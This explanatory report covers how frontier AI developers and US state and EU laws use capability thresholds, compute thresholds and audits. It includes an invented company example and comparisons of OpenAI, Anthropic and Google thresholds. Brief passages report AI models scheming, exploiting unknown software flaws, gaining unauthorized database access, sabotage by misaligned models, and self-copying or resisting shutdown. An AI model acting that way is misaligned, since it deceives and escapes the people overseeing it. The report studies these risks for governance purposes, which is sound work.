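# Capability thresholds and audit requirements for frontier AI

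## Why frontier AI is governed by thresholds and audits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Since 2023, many of the companies that train these models (frontier developers) have published documents, usually called safety frameworks, that list the abilities they would consider dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Each of these abilities is a capability threshold. Once a model has one, the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. The frameworks also describe the tests and who makes the decisions. California, New York and Illinois have written this practice into law for the largest developers. Illinois will also require an annual audit by an outside party, starting in 2028.

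### Why developers test for abilities after training

A frontier model gets its abilities from training, not from instructions engineers write. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, against a broad body of data, and the developer finds out afterwards what the model can do. The maker of a drug or a bridge starts from an intended use that inspectors can check the product against, but a frontier model has no such defined use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the underlying type of model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to a wide range of tasks.

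Testing afterwards is difficult. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that a model that fails a test may pass when someone words the request differently, trains it a little further or gives it tools. Testers therefore have to try to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A model can also pass only because it has memorized similar questions from the web.

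Legislators decide which models to regulate using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that a developer can count without testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the state of the art, because risk is more closely related to what a model can do than to the computation used to train it.

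Few others learn what a developer learns from its tests. An outsider who reads a published score usually cannot tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would be useful to someone building one. Outsiders may also have no access to a model in internal deployment, meaning that the developer uses it for its own work before or without releasing it publicly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in knowledge inside companies, between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including senior management and the board.

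Developers also have reasons not to examine their own models too closely. They compete on speed, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so a launch can proceed. These pressures are the main reason for having auditors with access to non-public information.

### The if-then commitment

Under a capability threshold, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. If Y is not ready, the developer holds back release or further training until it is.

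The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example of a capability threshold and the safeguards it would require. The threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model has this ability, determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from it, and the developer must store its weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse, and can run it without the developer's other safeguards.

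Threshold commitments appeal to people partly for political reasons. Those who think a dangerous ability is imminent and those who think it will never come can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects to pay for little beyond the tests. The commitment also helps a company plan, because a company that expects the ability in two years knows it must finish the security work by then. But the arrangement holds only while everyone agrees on what counts as having the ability, and much of the later dispute is about that definition.

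A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power set such limits as explicit numbers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers' frameworks typically do not. Risk is harder to measure than capability. A developer can test whether a model answers virology questions, but the chance that somebody will use the answers to kill people depends on how many people want to, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards hold. Capability is therefore an imperfect guide to risk, and a very capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download.

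### One model, from coverage to enforcement

Suppose that in 2028 an invented company, Larch, trains a model called Heron.

Larch used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Heron and had $2 billion in revenue the year before. The Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Heron qualifies. Larch also counts as a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, because its revenue was above $500 million.

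In its framework, Larch set a threshold for models that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Larch wrote that it will not release such a model without filters that block this help, and that it will guard the model's weights against theft by criminal groups.

Nobody can run the real experiment, so Larch runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model, Heron, can do. The test has 200 questions about things that go wrong in a laboratory, and working virologists average 60% on it. Larch has decided to act at 50%, which leaves a margin because the test is crude. Heron scores 41%. A second team then spends two weeks improving the prompts and gives Heron a search tool, and the score rises to 57%. Larch also measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Two groups of students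 attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, one with Heron and one with only the internet, and the Heron group succeeds more often.

*Safeguard.* Larch treats the threshold as reached, so it installs the filters and hires people to attack them. The attackers get through on the third day. Larch fixes the fault, and the attackers fail for the following month. Meanwhile, Larch moves the model's weights to better-protected machines.

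*Release decision.* Larch's staff write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that Heron is safe enough for public use. A committee of executives approves the release seven weeks late. If the filters had kept failing, the commitment would have required Larch to withhold Heron. One executive argues that Heron adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other available models already pose, because a rival sells an equally able model with weaker filters. Homewood and colleagues note that two real companies, Meta and OpenAI, also define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed.

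The next year, an outside auditor reads the test logs and interviews staff. Larch tested Heron as promised. Its own framework also required it to repeat the test after the upgrade, but it released the upgraded version in the autumn without doing so. The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework.

The Illinois attorney general could now seek a civil penalty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

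### Tests, compliance audits and adequacy assessments

No one outside Larch asked whether 50% was a sensible threshold or whether filters of that kind were enough. The auditor did a compliance audit, which checks only whether a developer did what its framework or the law says, so a developer can pass by faithfully following a lax framework. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. A capability evaluation tests the model itself, and it can be sound even if the company then ignores the result.

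The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, which is why *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it relatively modest. Trade groups including NetChoice still opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards to audit against. The Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create a supply of auditors. This reply seems fair for compliance audits, because auditors can check a developer against its own document, provided the document is concrete enough. The lack of settled standards is a more serious obstacle to adequacy assessments, which require someone to decide how much protection is enough.

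Outsiders have begun to judge whether companies' safety frameworks are adequate, using what the companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against a common set of criteria. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether companies follow their frameworks, because the evidence is in internal logs and meeting records. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described outside checks on compliance as limited and found no standardized external audits.

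Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, with deep access to non-public material. They also propose the AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit can give. Another proposal would have governments credential or license assessors as independent verification organizations.

### From company policies to the first audit mandate

METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, introduced the idea of capability-threshold policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December.

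A handful of company policies became something like an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, saying when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the threshold. Governments made a vaguer commitment, with 27 nations agreeing to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

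The commitments were voluntary, and companies only partly followed through. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

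In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols before training and submit to third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis of its successor, SB 53. SB 1047 did not become law, but SB 53 did, on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face a civil penalty, but it does not require audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

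New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed in negotiations before the governor signed the act in December 2025. Illinois kept the audit requirement in its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual independent audit as the significant step beyond California and New York.

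### Self-defined thresholds and unpredictable abilities

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. As a result, the laws also adopted the companies' own thresholds. In California and Illinois, a developer must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The developer chooses which ability to test, defines it, designs the test and sets the passing mark.

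Companies have used that freedom in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls thresholds an essential element of safety frameworks in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies it compared. Critics say many existing thresholds are too vague to trigger anything reliably. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews these criticisms and gives an example from OpenAI's first framework, "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently.

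When crossing a threshold requires expensive safeguards or a pause, a company also has a motive not to declare that its model has crossed it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it also dropped its commitment to pause.

The argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they hold much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's law on roughly this ground. In this arrangement, companies design the risk management and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it. The strength of this defense depends on how well public bodies can check the evidence, and in California their means of doing so are still limited.

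Better-written thresholds would still be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything a future model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. By the end of 2024, testers had found signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals developers did not intend, in GPT-4's successor o1. Pistillo notes that the framework did not cover scheming. Since then, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report, models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

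Policymakers face what has been called an evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to harm. If-then commitments, which require safeguards once a model has a specified ability, seem to ease this dilemma because most of the burden arises only when that ability appears. But they work only if someone has named the ability beforehand and testing detects it before the model is in use.

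## Which models and companies the rules cover

The European Union sets the compute threshold for the most advanced models at 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and Illinois set it at 10²⁶. All three states use a $500 million revenue threshold for "large" frontier developers, counting affiliates' revenue.

In the states, a general-purpose model above the threshold is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer shows that it falls short of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer cannot rebut this presumption by citing its safeguards. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a rough sign that a model that generates language, images or video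 is general-purpose, a status that carries lighter duties.

These rules don't cover most companies that work with AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. According to Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the EU's duties apply to models on the market, so they generally don't cover models that a company keeps for internal research.

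### Estimating training computation

The Commission gives a simple approximation for large models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

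Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) takes an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over both thresholds. With half the parameters and the same data, the estimate is 6 × 10²⁵, which is over only the EU threshold.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters would overstate this tenfold. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only active parameters. The state laws give no formula, but they also refer to operations, so the same reasoning should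 apply.

A developer can instead estimate training compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes training achieves half of that. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 23,000 chips running for 100 days. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is enough to leave the mixture-of-experts model's status in doubt.

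### Later training and modified models

After the main training run, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, counts the operations used for both, along with those used for any other "material modifications". New York and Illinois use the same wording. If the developer of the 6 × 10²⁵ model used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the model would become a frontier model in all three states.

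The EU count is broader in some ways. It generally covers all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including the generation of private synthetic training data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score the attempts in reinforcement learning.

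In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure can use fixed thresholds instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models as a third of 10²⁵ operations.

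California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the compute threshold. This seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly considered wording that addressed this case directly. The original developer would not be responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and that person would be responsible only if they met the definition themselves. Under this approach, someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals using little computation would have no duties under the frontier law, and the original developer would have none for the altered copy.

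### Current counts and forecasts

As of mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and could not rule out 22 more. Its only numerical estimates above 10²⁶ were 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The number of models above each level will have risen since. After Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the legal news site Mondaq still described only a handful of models as above 10²⁶.

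Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the most widely repeated forecast, projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other models would be distributed below that maximum as in past years. Its other scenarios for 2030 range from 61 models, if investment levels off and few developers keep up with the leaders, to 528, if investment booms and spreads across many developers. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For the EU threshold, they forecast 103 to 306, with a median of 165.

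These forecasts probably understate the number of releases regulators will have to handle. Epoch counts one model per main training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one. But the state laws require a new report for each substantially modified version.

The number of companies is much smaller. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies. It also said that no existing model passed 10²⁶ training operations, which conflicts with Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

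### Why legislators use compute

Models trained with more computation tend to do better on tests of ability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the amount before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Testing the finished model could not give such early notice. The estimate is also easy to make, since the developer already has the numbers.

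Training computation is much harder for outsiders to check. Many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data, so Epoch often has to estimate computation from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch used Anthropic's remarks about cost and could only narrow the total to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, which covers almost the whole range between the EU and state thresholds. A regulator needs access to a developer's records to know whether that developer has crossed a threshold.

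### Dangerous models below the line

Distillation is the most direct way for a capable model to fall below a compute threshold. A developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The EU does not count the large model's training computation toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them written by the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the generated text is private, the developer must also count the computation used to produce it, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is below every threshold except 10²³.

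JD Supra reports that New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million. Neither the amended act nor California's law has such a clause.

Training methods also improve, and Epoch cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years at the slower rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 3 × 10²⁵, which is below the state threshold but above the EU's. At the faster rate, it would need less than 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both.

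A model can also get better results by doing more computation when someone uses it, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. A count of training operations doesn't include this computation, so two models with the same count may differ greatly in what they can do for a user who pays for more of it.

The rules also leave out specialist models. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data for general output, and the EU rules exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, so changing the compute threshold would not close this gap. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ operations and found none, but a smaller model could still help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

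A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025. Whether legislators should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, where new abilities are likely to appear first, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But an ability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when a mid-sized model has it, and better training methods will keep making models at 10²⁶ operations more capable. The EU's definition follows the frontier because it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. California's annual review has the same aim, although the legislature acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

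### Other ways to decide coverage

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It must by law consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, how complicated the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These are also sensible tests for the alternatives to compute, as long as each alternative is also judged on how closely it tracks danger.

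Revenue is simple and comparatively easy to verify, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties. But a company's revenue is only weakly related to how dangerous its models are. If the invented company Larch had earned $400 million instead of $2 billion, its model Heron would have been just as useful to someone making a weapon, but Illinois would not have required a framework or an audit. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and nothing yet to sell would also be exempt from both. The $500 million threshold was also partly a political compromise, since the California State Assembly lists the increase from $100 million among the changes made to address opposition to SB 53.

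A threshold based on spending would cover AI developers that have no revenue. New York's original act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change made compliance easier for companies operating in both states, but it removed the better measure of who is building powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would use both measures and require full licensing only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

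A trigger based on capability would track danger most closely, and it would catch distilled models and others trained with little compute. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier this way, including any model within a year of the state of the art. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and developers are only obliged to test models that are covered. Quick public benchmarks could partly solve this problem. The Commission already considers actual and forecast benchmark scores when a developer contests a model's classification, and regulators could use similar scores to screen models below the compute threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to test such a model halfheartedly, though, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model isn't capable enough to be covered.

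An agency can also designate models one at a time. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

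The states have no comparable power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this with recommendations from the Department of Technology, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them. A recent federal executive order leaves the definition of a frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency, but only for a voluntary scheme.

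The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation seems better than a compute threshold alone, because the Commission can designate a distilled or unusually efficient model without waiting for new legislation. But the Commission has to find out about the model first, and developers don't have to notify it about models below the threshold. Designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so a small model built solely for biology would be outside the rules.

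## How a capability threshold is written

Companies write most of their capability thresholds as a sentence or two of prose, whereas legislators can define a frontier model with a number. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry and calls the lower one High. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats.

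This wording and the definitions around it contain six elements. The threat is a known chemical or biological agent, the actor is a novice, and the ability is helping that novice succeed. The baseline is what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. The severity is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines in a footnote as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The response is a set of safeguards that OpenAI must have in place before release, plus security for the weights.

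Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1, have similar thresholds. Google calls its own Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports the wording of the individual levels. The three companies' lower thresholds for biological and similar weapons compare as follows:

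| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Known chemical or biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |
| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Ability | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create the threat | Gives uplift that adds to expected harm |
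| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe" scale |
| Response | Protections at least as strong as its current ones | Safeguards before release, security for the weights | Review of the remaining risk before release, security for the weights |

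### Actor, baseline and severity

Google describes the attacker by resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI do so by training. A microbiologist working alone with little money is a low-resourced actor but has far more than a basic technical background. A model that helped such people but not novices could therefore cross Google's threshold and neither of the others. OpenAI also specifies that the background be "relevant", so a graduate in electrical engineering has a basic technical background in Anthropic's sense but perhaps not a relevant one in OpenAI's.

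A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds two percentage points. Each model adds only two points to its predecessor's rate, but the fifth is ten points above the 2021 rate. Google goes furthest by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. However, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider marginal risk, even after its own model has crossed the threshold.

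The severity figures seem to have less effect on where the thresholds lie. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It sets the level of harm much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But its upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If the level of harm determined the thresholds, reducing it from thousands of deaths to 50 should have lowered them. OpenAI appears to use severity mainly to decide which dangers need a threshold.

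### Words that need judgment

The hardest words to apply in Anthropic's version are "significantly help" and "basic technical backgrounds". The invented company Larch used similar wording for its model Heron. Suppose that in Larch's trial, 4 of the 50 students with only the internet complete the stand-in task, against 9 of the 50 with Heron. Larch could argue that Heron helps significantly, because it more than doubled the success rate, from 8% to 18%. Larch could also argue that it doesn't, because more than four-fifths of the students with Heron still failed and a gap of this size between groups this small could easily be due to chance. The result could also change if Larch recruited biology students instead of engineers, and both groups fit "basic technical backgrounds".

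In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic uses "significantly" again when it says a developer should argue that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough then both depend partly on the same undefined word.

Google has a similar problem with "severe". In April 2026 it added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell the two apart in practice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments for the two kinds of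 level.

Companies have a reasonable argument for leaving room for judgment. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger a response too early. A broad phrase such as "significantly help" can cover assistance that nobody foresaw. But the company interprets the phrase itself, and it has a motive to release the model.

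A threshold is easier to assess when it compares the model with a human expert. Anthropic's second threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic has in mind something like a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Assessors can ask these specialists whether the model's work could replace theirs, which is a clearer question than whether its help is significant. They still have to decide whether a model crosses the threshold if it matches the specialists at design but not at production.

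A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's upper threshold for biology, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment. The attacker's starting skill doesn't matter in the second case because there is no human actor.

### Cyberattacks, manipulation and misaligned models

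OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.

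On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

"Many" is hard to apply even when the evidence is impressive. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Firefox and Linux are only two products, but they run on a very large number of machines, so whether they amount to "many systems" depends on whether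 one counts products or machines. The definition may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework.

The August announcement also shows that a company has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice starts safeguards earlier than the written definition requires and makes uncertainty count against release. Google applies the same idea in its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers cases where significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". The GovAI author calls this definition notably vague and doubts that outsiders can tell which tests would show whether a model meets it. Such a threshold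 also depends on how hard the company tries to rule the danger out, because a weak test may seem to do so.

Anthropic's third threshold, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, depends partly on how people use the model. It covers AI systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A developer could therefore cross this threshold by relying more on an existing model, without training a new one.

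Google has an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, which applies to models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. OpenAI's main framework has no threshold for manipulation. It sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria: the route to severe harm is plausible, developers can measure the relevant ability, and the harm is severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Abilities that don't meet all five, including a model's capacity to copy itself and resist shutdown, go on a research list instead. The measurability criterion keeps OpenAI from writing thresholds it cannot test, but a serious danger may have no threshold because the science is immature.

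### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns models that automate research, for now AI research in particular. Faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. This threshold is the most quantitative of the four, and a model can cross it by replacing researchers or by speeding up progress.

Anthropic's models meet the replacement threshold if they can do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year or less would qualify. Allowing the higher cost seems sensible, since a model that is too expensive to replace anyone this year may be cheap enough next year.

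The acceleration threshold is met only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities as a whole improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. This rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

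Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

The year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation. At double the rate, developers make two normal years of progress in one, and the second year's gain multiplies the first:

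9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate therefore requires an 81-fold gain in a year, rather than 18-fold. This is harder than it may sound, because most of the extra gain would have to come from methods, which automated researchers can improve much faster than anyone can build chip factories. If computation still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3).

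The doubling also refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for instance, researchers would need to become four times as productive to double progress.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI could double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold if it only restored the normal rate. For example, progress from other sources might slow to a threefold gain a year, and AI tools might bring it back to the normal ninefold, which is two threefold gains. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could well continue at the same pace instead of speeding up. This fits its aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers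 without crossing the threshold, as long as the models could not yet replace all its staff.

The numbers leave less room for disagreement but do not eliminate it, because Anthropic does not specify a unit for capabilities as a whole, and people can reasonably differ on how much of a speedup is due to automation. In February, when an earlier version of the threshold was in force, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

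OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at a much faster pace. Its models would have to produce an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Using the figures from Anthropic's example, five years of normal progress in one year would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. A superhuman research agent would also meet the Critical definition, even before any speedup appeared. The High level comes much earlier, when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

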